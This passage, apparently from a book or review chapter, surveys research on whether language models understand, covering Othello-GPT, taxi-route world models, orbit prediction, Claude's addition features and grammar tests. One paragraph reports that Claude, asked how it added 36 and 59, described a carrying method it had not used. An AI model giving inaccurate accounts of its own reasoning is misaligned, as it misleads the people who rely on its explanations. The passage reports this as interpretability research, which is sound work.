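Li and colleagues then trained probes to read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the network's internal activity. Linear probes, which can only add up the activity with fixed weights, were wrong about at least 20 per cent of squares. Non-linear probes, which were small networks, were wrong about as few as 1.7 per cent of squares for the network trained on random games and 9.4 per cent for the one trained on championship games. When applied to an untrained network, non-linear probes were wrong about 25 per cent of squares, which suggests that they were not just working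 out the board by themselves.

The best evidence came from interventions in which Li and colleagues altered the network's activity in the middle of its calculation until the probe read one disc as the opposite colour, then let the network finish. If the network used this representation to choose moves, its choices should have fitted the altered board. Over 1,000 positions, it averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves it chose and legal moves it left out. Its choices before the intervention would have averaged 2.68 errors on the altered boards. The method worked just as well on 1,000 boards that no legal game could reach, so the network could not have been recalling similar positions from its training.

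### Mine and yours

The linear probes had failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, instead trained linear probes to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. These probes were up to 99.6 per cent accurate, compared with about 75 per cent for the colour probes.

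A black disc that stays in place for two turns is "mine" when black is about to move and "yours" when white is. A linear probe for "black" would therefore have to reverse how it reads the same direction in the network's activity each turn, which it cannot do with fixed weights. The network's scheme suits the game well, because the rule for legal moves is the same for both players once the discs are labelled "mine" and "yours". But researchers first thought of a different scheme, and Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network.

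This discovery also made the interventions simpler. To change the owner of a disc, Nanda and colleagues just added the "mine" or "yours" direction for that square to the network's activity. The resulting moves averaged 0.10 errors per position. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) later trained seven different language models on Othello and reported that all seven learned the layout of the board and developed very similar features for it.

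Yet the network may not always rely on its board. Nanda and colleagues checked at which layer the complete board and the legal moves first became readable. From about the middle of the game, the network often had all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the board, increasingly so towards the end. They suggest that simple rules of thumb may be enough by then, since few squares are empty and an empty square is increasingly likely to be a legal move.

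That explanation is only a hypothesis, and the network still used its internal board. When Nanda and colleagues altered that board in the second half of the game, the network's moves changed to match, with 0.11 errors per position instead of 1.99. The network may combine the board with shortcuts, or it may make an initial prediction in its early layers and use the board to correct it later.

### Directions through Manhattan

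In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked whether a network could learn the street map of Manhattan from directions alone. Their records of real taxi rides gave only the pick-up and drop-off points, so they generated routes between them on a map with 4,580 intersections. Each training example gave a start and a destination, followed by directions such as north, north, east. They trained one network on the shortest routes, another on the shortest routes in simulated traffic, and a third on random routes.

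All three networks did well on journeys that were not in their training data. Between 96 and 99 per cent of their routes were drivable, and the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97 per cent of the time. A linear probe could also identify the current intersection from each network's activity more than 90 per cent of the time. By the usual standards, the networks seemed to have learned the map.

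Vafa and colleagues argue that these standards are too easy to meet, and illustrate this with a version of Connect Four. Two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until every column is full. A move is legal if the column is not already full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, would make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

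A better test has to look further ahead. Vafa and colleagues base theirs on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result from the theory of formal languages. For a system with a finite number of states, two histories lead to the same state exactly when every continuation that is possible after one is also possible after the other. Let L(s) be the set of continuations that a network accepts after a route s, where accepting a continuation means giving every step in it a probability above 1 per cent. Two tests follow:

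- Compression: if routes s₁ and s₂ reach the same intersection and have the same destination, then L(s₁) should equal L(s₂).
- Distinction: if they reach different intersections, L(s₁) and L(s₂) should differ where the real streets do.

For example, a driver who goes north twice might then be able to turn east if she started at one corner but not at another. A network with the right map should accept "north, north, east" only from the first corner. Recall is the share of such real differences that the network captures.

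Vafa and colleagues then added detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random direction available at that intersection. They made sure the destination could still be reached.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes, no detours | 1% detours | 10% detours | 50% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10% | 20% | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
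| Shortest in traffic | 5% | 24% | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random | 50% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

The compression test is strict. A single mismatch among 30 sampled continuations counts as a failure, so a network can score 10 per cent without being wrong about 90 per cent of turns. But the detours show that the failures matter in practice. The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 40 steps, so with a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each step, about a third of journeys would include one. About a third of the routes failed, so the network trained on shortest routes probably recovered from very few detours.

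Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that the networks' routes implied. Their program used real streets wherever it could and added a new one only when a route required it. Even for the network trained on random routes, the result contained impossible streets, such as one labelled northwest that ran east, and many that would need flyovers. To test whether a good map with occasional mistakes could explain this, they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate. The map drawn from those routes looked much more like Manhattan. These drawings show what the streets would have to be like for the routes to make sense, rather than anything stored in the network.

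The two versions of Othello-GPT performed very differently on the same tests. The version trained on random games scored 98 per cent on compression and 100 per cent on distinction recall, while the version trained on championship games scored 0 and 27 per cent. The championship version completed only 5 per cent of games without an illegal move when the researchers replaced 10 per cent of its moves with other legal ones.

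One explanation is that expert games and shortest routes rarely include the consequences of a bad move or a wrong turn, so a network can do well without learning them. But the random data sets were also much larger, so the results do not separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. For the street maps, one network was trained on 91 million random routes and a smaller network on 2.9 million shortest routes.

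### Orbits without gravity

Kepler discovered that each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, which was enough to predict where it would be. Newton explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that applies to much else besides planets:

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

Newton's law of gravitation, F = Gm₁m₂/r², gives the force F between two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r, where G is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), some of whom worked on the taxi study, wanted to know whether a network trained to predict orbits would arrive at anything like this law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, they trained a transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

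Someone who knows Newton's law can use it to work out new quantities from a few measurements. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained the network a little further to predict the force on each planet in our solar system, giving it the true force at 1 per cent of the points. Its predictions for the rest were poor. They then trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of systems, and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted the network's predictions. Five samples produced five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not include the distance. A simple program given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

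The strange formulas are weaker evidence than they look, because the search will return some formula even if the predictions follow no law. Newton's law also includes the planet's mass, which is almost impossible to infer from its orbit because a heavy planet and a light one can follow the same path around a star. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by giving the network two true forces from each test system. In the test on our own solar system, they scaled the forces so that mass did not matter, and the network still failed. That failure is better evidence that the network had not learned Newton's law in a form it could apply to a new task.

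Knowing the law from text did not help much either. Vafa and colleagues gave three general-purpose language models, including OpenAI's o3, a planet's positions at 450 times and the force at ten of them, without telling them that these numbers were forces. Most of the models' estimates of the remaining forces were poor, although their training text must have included Newton's law many times. The experiment was small, with only five solar systems, and newer models have since surpassed the ones it tested.

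### Kepler or Newton

In a follow-up, *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute the failure to the design of the network. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. As with the numbers in modular addition, nothing in the input indicated which tokens were neighbours. Probing the original network, Liu and colleagues found that it had learned the order of the positions only roughly, so that a circular orbit became four fuzzy clusters of points. Because the network could not represent distance accurately, it could hardly calculate a force that depends on distance.

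They therefore trained new networks on the coordinates themselves, with some random noise added to make the predictions more stable. They also varied how many past positions the network could use. In Newton's physics two are enough if they are close together in time:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + a(Δt)²

Here Δt is the time between positions and a is the acceleration due to gravity, which depends on where the planet is now. A network given only two positions has to compute something equivalent to a, but one given 100 positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve.

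The probes found this difference. When the network had a memory of two positions, they could read the force almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999) and the dimensions of the ellipse less well (about 0.9). With 100 positions, R² was about 0.9 for the force and 0.998 for the ellipse. The network with the longer memory also made more accurate predictions, so training for accuracy alone would favour Kepler's approach over Newton's.

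This makes it plausible that a transformer can represent gravitational force. But the evidence comes only from probes, whereas Vafa and colleagues tested whether their network could apply the law to a new task. Every simulated sun also had the same mass, so the networks did not have to learn how mass affects the force. The researchers gave the networks a memory of two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law.

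Liu and colleagues' description of the Keplerian network as a mere curve-fitter seems too harsh. Planets move in ellipses, so a network that represents those ellipses has captured something true about orbits, though its understanding is shallower than Newton's.

### An incomplete world model, or none?

These networks suggest defining partial understanding of a world as having an internal model that is accurate over some range of cases, but that is incoherent elsewhere or that the system sometimes bypasses. The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games comes close to fully understanding the board, though it may use shortcuts late in the game. Beckmann and Queloz would call this state-of-the-world understanding, the middle of their three tiers. The taxi network trained on random routes understands less of its world. It distinguishes places and copes with detours, but half the time it treats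 two routes to the same place differently.

A sceptic could say that the taxi network has no world model at all, rather than an incomplete one. A map gives the same answer about a corner whichever route the driver took to get there. If the network's answers depend on the route, there may be no single map that contains the errors. The 2025 study raises a similar doubt about Othello. When Vafa and colleagues trained networks further to reproduce the board, the boards were often wrong but still had the correct set of legal moves, as if the networks had recovered only enough of the board to determine those moves. They also cite a 2024 analysis by jylin04 and others, which found that Othello-GPT's calculations amount to a "bag of heuristics", or collection of rules of thumb, rather than a coherent model.

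As with bicycles, though, many people would fail the sceptic's standard. A visitor may reach the same city square from two directions without realising it. Rules of thumb could also add up to a world model if together they calculate the board and the network then uses the result, as the interventions on Othello-GPT indicate. What networks learn from Othello moves can also help with tasks other than finding legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer to judge whether black or white had more discs, it was right 96 per cent of the time if it had first learned to predict moves, and 75 per cent if it had not. However, the earlier training made no difference on their own measure of whether a network treats identical boards alike when it learns a new task.

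The disagreement is partly about words. In the taxi study, Vafa and colleagues define recovering a world model as accepting all the valid sequences and no others, so a network either recovers it or doesn't, but they use their tests to measure how close a network comes. The disagreement is also about whether the network stores each fact about its world once and uses it everywhere. If a taxi network had a single faulty map, correcting one street in it should correct every route that uses the street, whereas separate rules for different journeys would each need their own correction. Othello-GPT behaves as though it has a single board, because changing one disc changes the legal moves that depend on it. The tests of the taxi networks rely mainly on their outputs, so they cannot settle the question, but a network that usually fails to complete a valid route after one detour looks more like it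 has separate rules than a single faulty map.

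## A three-tier account of understanding, and how one model adds two numbers

A language model can contain general structures, such as a map, alongside separate rules for particular cases. According to Beckmann and Queloz, it usually runs both in parallel, often on a single question. They sort the better structures into three tiers of understanding, place recitation and shortcuts below those tiers, and ask how much people should trust a system that mixes them all.

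### Concepts, facts and principles

Like many philosophers, Beckmann and Queloz take understanding to be a grasp of connections. Each tier connects different things and needs a different structure inside the network:

| Tier | What the system connects | Structure | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different appearances of one thing | Feature | A description and a photograph of the same bridge |
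| State-of-the-world | Concepts, in the way the facts connect them | Links between features | The Golden Gate Bridge is in San Francisco |
| Principled | Facts that follow from one rule | Circuit | The sums in modular addition |

The first tier also covers connections that are part of a concept's meaning, such as that cats are mammals. Facts that could have been otherwise, such as that Marie Curie was a physicist, belong to the second tier. A model stores many of these facts in its weights. In an idealised example, a neuron that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge activates one that represents San Francisco, because a large weight connects them. Real features are spread across many neurons, but a layer can link them in the same way. These links stay fixed once training ends, but Othello-GPT keeps track of a changing board, and so has what Beckmann and Queloz call dynamic understanding.

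The third tier draws on philosophers such as Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher, who held that science explains the world by deriving many facts from a few principles. The main example of this tier is the modular addition network. An induction head can continue any repeated sequence, but it falls short of this tier because its rule does not connect any facts.

The tiers mostly measure something like depth of understanding, not breadth, so a system in a higher tier does not necessarily understand more. The modular addition network reaches the top tier with a rule for 12,769 sums, while most of what a large model has learned about San Francisco may belong to the lower two.

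Michael Tamir and Elay Shech proposed a looser scheme in *Machine understanding and deep learning representation* (2023). They took three signs of understanding from the philosophical literature: robust and reliable performance, task-relevant information, and well-structured representations. Their scheme counts what a system can do as well as what is inside it, so it would satisfy Dr Benchmark better than the three tiers do. The taxi network trained on shortest routes would get a mixed result, since it did well on ordinary journeys but poorly after detours. The tiers raise the more specific question of whether that network has a map at all.

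### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

Texts refer to the Golden Gate Bridge in many ways and languages, and a model predicts text better if it treats these references alike. In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic looked for features in Claude 3 Sonnet that respond to the same thing however a text refers to it. A layer has fewer neurons than things to represent, so its features overlap. To separate them, the researchers trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild a layer's activity from a much longer list of candidate features, using only a few at a time. This produced millions of features, including one for the bridge.

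Beckmann and Queloz report that the researchers found the feature to be sensitive to the bridge. It became active for phrases such as "the colored bridge in SF", in several languages and even for pictures. A feature for bridges in general, or for famous landmarks, would also have responded to these inputs, so the researchers checked that this feature was specific too. They found that it was most active only when the input involved the Golden Gate Bridge. It responded weakly at most to similar bridges and other sights in San Francisco.

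A feature could be sensitive and specific without affecting anything the model writes. When Templeton and colleagues amplified this one, Claude kept steering conversations back to the bridge. They then fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form. Claude normally answers that it has none, but this time it claimed to be the Golden Gate Bridge.

The intervention shows that the feature can influence the output. It is weaker evidence of what the feature ordinarily does, because no normal text would push its activity to ten times its maximum. The case for calling the feature a concept depends on all three results together and on its links to other features, such as the one for San Francisco.

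### Old principles and new ones

The modular addition network found its rule during training and could not change it afterwards. Beckmann and Queloz call this crystallized understanding, after the psychologists' term for learned knowledge and practised skill. A system with fluid understanding could also find a new principle on the spot. The usual test of this is ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second (for example, blue squares fall until they hit a red one), then apply it to a new grid.

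Beckmann and Queloz write that people find these puzzles intuitive and that language models typically have a harder time. That judgement was already doubtful for the original puzzles. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved only about 5 per cent of them, but in December 2024 Chollet reported that the company's o3 model had solved 75.7 per cent of a set kept out of public view, and 87.5 per cent with about 172 times as much computing power.

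The gap between o3's two scores suggests that a low score on such a test may partly reflect an auxiliary factor, in this case a limit on computing power. The high scores are also ambiguous, because OpenAI had trained o3 on most of the puzzles available for practice, so some of its apparent discoveries may have been crystallized understanding. The distinction is still useful, but poor performance on the original ARC puzzles is no longer a good example of how models differ from people.

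### Adding 36 and 59

Addition shows how several mechanisms can contribute to one answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, using the same method they had used to trace the model's steps from Dallas to Austin. To find out what each feature responds to, they also recorded its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

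They found that the model works on the size of the sum and on its last digit in parallel:

1. One path estimates the size. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92.
2. Another path works out the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for sums ending in 5.
3. The two results combine, and the model answers 95.

Beckmann and Queloz mention another path that gives the last two digits, 95. The second path works like the table of one-digit sums that children memorise, but the schoolbook method has nothing like the first.

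A rough estimate is enough because numbers with the same last digit are ten apart. Of the numbers ending in 5, 95 is 3 away from 92, while 85 is 7 away and 105 is 13 away. In this simplified version, the model gets the right answer if its estimate is off by less than 5. It never has to carry, because the estimate puts the answer in the nineties. An estimate below 90 would lead to 85, which is also what a person gets by forgetting to carry, but an estimate above 100 would lead to 105, which forgetting to carry would never produce.

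Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model for the sum in one word. After it answered correctly, they asked how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. That method works, but the model hadn't used it. When they traced how it had produced the 95 in this conversation, they found the same features as before. They explain that the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add separately.

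This is a problem for Leyton-Brown and Shoham's proposed formal test, which would let an examiner ask fewer questions if a system showed the procedure it used. Claude's explanation would qualify it for fewer questions unless somebody looked inside the model. However, the model had to answer in one word. If it had written out the steps first, it might really have used the schoolbook method.

The feature for adding 6 and 9 is useful beyond sums like this one. It became active in a table of astronomical observations, where the model had to predict the end of a period that started at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes. In a list of academic references, it helped to predict the year in which volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year for volume 36 was 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for adding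 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

This is good evidence that Claude has a general component for addition rather than just a list of memorised sums. Denying Claude any understanding merely because people add differently would be what some philosophers call mechanistic chauvinism. But Lindsey and colleagues chose their examples from cases where their method worked, and it gives a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they try. They also trace a simplified copy of the model, so they confirm important findings by intervening in the original.

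Whether the model uses a collection of tricks or one method may depend on how researchers describe it. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark examined three mid-sized models and found that they represent numbers along a kind of helix. The helix is like a spiral staircase, where height corresponds to a number's size and the position around the staircase repeats, as last digits do. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by manipulating these helices with the Clock algorithm, the rotation method that the modular addition network uses. Claude's estimate of the sum's size and its path for the last digit could be two aspects of a similar calculation.

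### Separating recitation from reasoning

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for a mixture of mechanisms across a whole model. They divided the weights into components and measured how much the loss rises when a component changes slightly. For a small change,

increase in loss ≈ ½ × curvature × (size of change)²

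A component that stores one memorised passage can have a very high curvature for that passage and almost none for any other text. If its curvature is 1,000 for one passage in 10,000 and zero for the rest, its average is 0.1. A moderately useful component with a curvature of 1 for every passage has a higher average. Removing the components with the lowest average curvature should therefore remove recitation and spare general skills.

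Merullo and colleagues did this in three of the 32 layers of OLMo-2, an open model with seven billion weights. The original model could complete 99.9 per cent of a set of memorised passages word for word, and the edited one only 3.4 per cent. The procedure did not need to be told which passages to remove, although the researchers had used other memorised passages to choose the layers. The effect on other tasks varied widely:

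| Task | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78 per cent on questions about who runs a given company, but changed little on questions about each country's largest city. In one arithmetic problem, both versions of the model worked out that three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep. The original correctly added these up to 260. The edited version followed exactly the same steps but got the final sum wrong, writing 220.

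The separation was imperfect, since the edited model also became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. To explain the damage to arithmetic, Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised many sums, or may calculate them with precise machinery that other tasks rarely use. Removing either would have the same effect, so a component that few tasks use is not necessarily shallow. The experiment therefore ranks tasks more reliably by how widely their machinery is shared than by how well the model understands them.

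### Can a mixture be trusted?

Beckmann and Queloz argue that this mixture weakens trust even in a model with some real understanding. We cannot tell from a high score whether a few general mechanisms produced it or many shortcuts. Worse mechanisms can also override a good one. In research on syllogisms, for instance, a model contained a circuit that followed logical form correctly, but other mechanisms that responded to the plausibility of the statements could override it. If all apples are vegetations and all vegetations are institutions, then some apples are institutions, provided there are any apples. The model was less likely to accept this argument than an equally valid one that apples are fruits.

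People have the same weakness. Psychologists call it belief bias, and Jonathan Evans and colleagues documented it in 1983. Beckmann and Queloz accept that people rely on shortcuts and competing processes, and that this alone should not disqualify a system. But they argue that people can also override a shortcut and look for a few principles that explain many facts. They regard this search for parsimony as a mark of mature understanding and a reason to trust those who have it. A language model can hold an enormous number of mechanisms and seems to lack any central control over them.

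That reply describes scientists better than it describes most people. Few of Lawson's participants had worked out the principles of a bicycle, yet we would trust most of them to ride one. That trust depends on a record of success in similar conditions, which a model can have too. Parsimony matters more in new conditions. If a system produces all its answers with one rule, someone who has checked the rule has good reason to expect the right answer in an untried case. If it uses a mixture of methods, a shortcut that caused no errors on the test may cause them elsewhere.

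Verification can provide the same assurance more directly. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a transformer to add whole numbers and verified its entire algorithm, including the rare cases, until they knew of no way for it to fail. A simple mechanism is easier to verify, but a mixture of mechanisms that passed the same checks would deserve the same trust. Such a check is a long way off for a model like Claude 3.5 Haiku, because researchers still lack a satisfying explanation of how it handles most prompts.

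Having several mechanisms can make a system safer, but only if their results are compared. A navigator who finds a ship's position by compass and again by the stars can compare the two and notice if one method has gone wrong. Claude's paths for 36 + 59 overlap and their effects combine, but Lindsey and colleagues describe no step that would detect a disagreement. Models that reason at length before they answer may be better at catching such disagreements, because they can reread their own work and correct it. Most of the circuits that Beckmann and Queloz discuss come from models that answered without first reasoning this way, so their conclusion is less secure for newer systems.

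### Does a circuit grasp anything?

A sceptic could accept all these findings and still deny that they show understanding. A pocket calculator also contains a compact circuit that works for every sum that fits on the display, yet hardly anyone would say that the calculator grasps the principle of addition. Beckmann and Queloz argue that the modular addition network meets the main conditions philosophers have set for explanatory understanding: its rule is true, unifies many facts, compresses them and gives correct answers in new cases. The calculator seems to meet most of these conditions too.

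They could reply that the network learned its rule from examples, whereas engineers built the calculator's circuit. But then understanding would depend partly on a system's history, and an exact copy of the network wired by hand would understand less than the original. Anyone who finds that absurd has to accept that the calculator understands addition a little or deny that the network does.

Features raise a similar doubt, because any system that predicts text well will contain something that correlates with what the text describes, and correlation is not enough for a concept. The causal tests on the bridge feature partly answer this doubt. Many philosophers also hold that it must be possible to misapply a concept. As Beckmann and Queloz report, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that models meet this condition, because training selects internal states for their effects and so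 gives them functions. If the bridge feature has the function of representing the Golden Gate Bridge, responding strongly to a different bridge is an error.

Researchers dispute the method for finding features. A sparse autoencoder can split one feature into several, and Thomas Heap and colleagues obtained interpretable features even from transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing. A plausible label for a feature is therefore weak evidence by itself.

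Even if a network represents something, it may do so in disconnected pieces. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, studied small networks that each draw a single picture, such as a skull. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained other networks in the standard way to draw the same pictures, with almost identical results. Changing one weight in the Picbreeder skull network could open the mouth or make an eye wink. Similar changes in the skull network trained in the standard way mostly distorted the picture. The researchers call this second network's representation fractured, because separate parts of the network duplicate work that one part could do, and entangled, because one part affects features of the picture that should vary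 independently.

They suggest that large models may have the same defect, which could make them worse at generalising and learning new things. This is a serious possibility, but training a network to draw one skull encourages far less reuse of its parts than training it to predict all kinds of text. Claude's addition feature shows that at least some reuse occurs, since the model apparently doesn't have a separate addition table for bibliographies.

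## Nested sentences: comparing models and people under equal conditions

If people do well on a test and a language model does badly, the test must have been fair before we can safely conclude that the model lacks an ability people have. In one comparison of how people and models handle complicated sentences, only the people had practised.

### Keys and cabinets

A verb has to agree with its subject, as in "The keys to the cabinet are", even when a sentence has two subjects and two verbs:

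The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red.

Here "are" agrees with "keys", and "holds" agrees with "man". Linguists call the sentence nested because one subject and its verb lie between another subject and its verb. To get both verbs right, a speaker has to remember that "keys" is plural while matching "holds" to the singular "man", and ignore the plural "cabinets" just before "holds".

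Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, examined an Italian language model with an older design than the transformer and found that only a handful of its 1,300 units tracked whether a distant subject was singular or plural. They predicted that the model would lose track of the inner subject because the outer one would already occupy those units, and it did. When the two subjects differed in number, the model did worse than chance on the inner verb, because it usually made that verb agree with the outer subject.

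They also tested 61 psychology students in Milan, who watched Italian sentences appear one word at a time and had to spot mistakes. Like the model, the students made more errors on the inner verb than on the outer one, even though the inner verb is closer to its subject. On the hardest sentences, the students beat chance, but only just (p = 0.028, meaning that guessing would produce a result this extreme about 3 per cent of the time).

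Two years later, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2022), in *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?*, tested eight transformers, including four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-2. They compared the probabilities that each model gave to the right and wrong forms of a verb. In short sentences such as "The keys that the man holds are", the GPT-2 models made hardly any errors on the inner verb. With a three-word phrase like "near the cabinets" added, they chose the wrong form more than half the time when the nouns were plural, singular and plural, as in the example above. Lakretz and colleagues concluded that transformers handle syntax in a brittle way compared with people. For the human side they relied on the Milan experiment, in which the conditions were very different:

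| | Students in Milan | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Told what kinds of mistakes to expect | None |
| Practice | 40 sentences before each of two sessions | None |
| Feedback | After every sentence | None |
| Task | Spot a mistake | Give the right verb a higher probability |
| Language | Italian | Mainly English |

Andrew Lampinen pointed out this mismatch in 2023. Millière and Rathkopf (2026) report in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* that he put a few examples in the models' prompts to match the preparation the students had received. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than any the students had faced.

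A few examples are far too little text to teach a model English verb agreement, so they probably helped it use something it had already learned. They might also have taught it a trick that works only on these tests, such as alternating plural and singular verbs. But the students could have learned the same kind of trick, because their practice sentences had the same structures as the test sentences, with different words. After all that practice, the students were barely above chance on the hardest sentences, which is weak evidence that people have an ability models lack.

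The results of another comparison of grammatical judgement also changed with the conditions. Vittoria Dentella and colleagues had people answer yes or no by pressing a key, but let models reply freely and then classified the replies. *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 outperformed people when asked the same question. On one type of nested sentence, people were right only 47.1 per cent of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

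Researchers can also make conditions more equal by giving people less help. *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023) gave each person a single test question without practice. Models trained to follow instructions did worse than people when they had no examples either, but largely matched them when given a few. Lampinen argues that tests without examples are a poor guide to a model's full competence. A model trained on a trillion tokens of mixed text has little indication of what kind of answer an examiner wants. The 2023 paper replies that such tests still matter, because many models are insensitive to instructions on many tasks. Both points seem right, but they concern different abilities. Examples are appropriate when testing whether a model can handle nested grammar, but not when testing whether it can work out what a stranger is asking.

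### Two ways to underestimate a machine

Researchers often warn against anthropomorphism, which is attributing human qualities to a machine without good evidence. Millière and Rathkopf think the effort to avoid it has encouraged the opposite mistake, anthropocentric bias, which is judging machines by human standards without justifying those standards. They describe two forms of this bias.

Auxiliary oversight is the assumption that a model must lack a competence if it fails a test of it. This ignores auxiliary factors that can cause failure, such as the missing instructions in the nested-sentence study. Researchers routinely ask whether a model succeeded by using a shortcut, but seldom ask whether it failed because of something unrelated to the competence being tested.

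Mechanistic chauvinism is the assumption that when a model succeeds by a method different from the human one, it cannot be really competent, however well the method works. Millière and Rathkopf argue that we should instead ask how general and flexible the method is. By that standard, a model that uses an unfamiliar procedure that works for any sum is competent at addition, while one that only looks up memorised sums is not.

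This standard still allows criticism of strange mechanisms. The Italian model's method can be criticized because it fails when the model has to track two distant subjects at once. That criticism applies whether or not people use a similar method, as Lakretz and colleagues thought they might.

### Why a competent system might fail

The clearest auxiliary factors are task demands, the parts of a test unrelated to the competence it is supposed to measure. To test whether animals recognise themselves, psychologists mark an animal's body and watch whether it uses a mirror to find and remove the mark. An animal that recognises itself might still fail because it doesn't care about the mark.

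Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, measured how such demands affected 13 models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. One grammar test used pairs like "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". The researchers either compared the probabilities the model gave to the two sentences, or asked it which was more grammatical and told it to answer 1 or 2. The question adds work because the model has to interpret it and connect its judgement to a number. The models generally did better when the researchers just compared probabilities.

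For tasks scored as right or wrong, Hu and Frank calculated a demand gap:

demand gap = ln(a / (1 − a)) − ln(b / (1 − b))

Here a is the model's accuracy under the less demanding method and b its accuracy under the more demanding one. A model that scores 90 per cent under the first and 60 per cent under the second has a gap of about 1.8. If demanding methods hide ability most in weak systems, as they seem to in young children, the gap should shrink as models grow. It shrank for grammar, though only just significantly (p = 0.046), and more clearly for analogies (p = 0.009). It did not shrink significantly for puzzles in which the intuitive answer is wrong. For example, if a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat, the coat costs $1.50, not $3.

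The demands of a test are separate from the difficulty of the skill it measures. Turning sums into stories adds a demand, while using larger numbers makes the sums themselves harder. But Hu and Frank acknowledge that their idea of a task demand is informal, and what counts as one depends on the ability being tested. For example, a model needs to be able to answer questions about grammar to teach English, but not to distinguish good sentences from bad ones.

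A limit on computation can also hide competence. A standard transformer does a fixed number of steps for each token, and theorists have shown that it cannot solve many step-by-step problems if it has to answer immediately. If it writes out its working first, every extra token gives it more computation, much as pencil and paper help a student who cannot do a sum in her head.

Jonas Geiping and colleagues built a model that can do extra computation before it answers by repeatedly updating its internal activity, without writing any text. Millière and Rathkopf illustrate the effect with a sentence about someone who makes lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and needs larger jars because the ___ are too big. After a few updates the model gave "jars" a higher probability than "glow sticks", but after more updates it gave the correct answer, "glow sticks". Its weights had not changed, so its first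 answer did not show that it couldn't solve the problem. Still, the ideal conditions for judging competence can't include unlimited computation, because then a program that tried every possible move in a maze would count as understanding mazes as well as one that could plan a route.

The remaining factor is interference between mechanisms. A bilingual child may fail a vocabulary test because the word in her other language comes to mind first. Similarly, the modular addition network gave wrong answers while memorised material still overrode the rule it had learned. Millière and Rathkopf treat this as competence hidden by interference. That is reasonable if the question is what the network has learned, but it doesn't help someone who needs correct answers.

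### Horses and infants

Psychologists who study animals have long worried about giving them too much credit. In 1894 the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule, now called Morgan's canon, that nobody should explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental ability if a lower one would explain it. A few years later, the case of a German horse called Clever Hans seemed to support the rule. Hans answered questions about arithmetic, clocks and music by tapping a hoof, and a commission declared his abilities genuine in 1904. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when Hans could not see the questioner's face. The horse was stopping his taps in response to slight facial movements.

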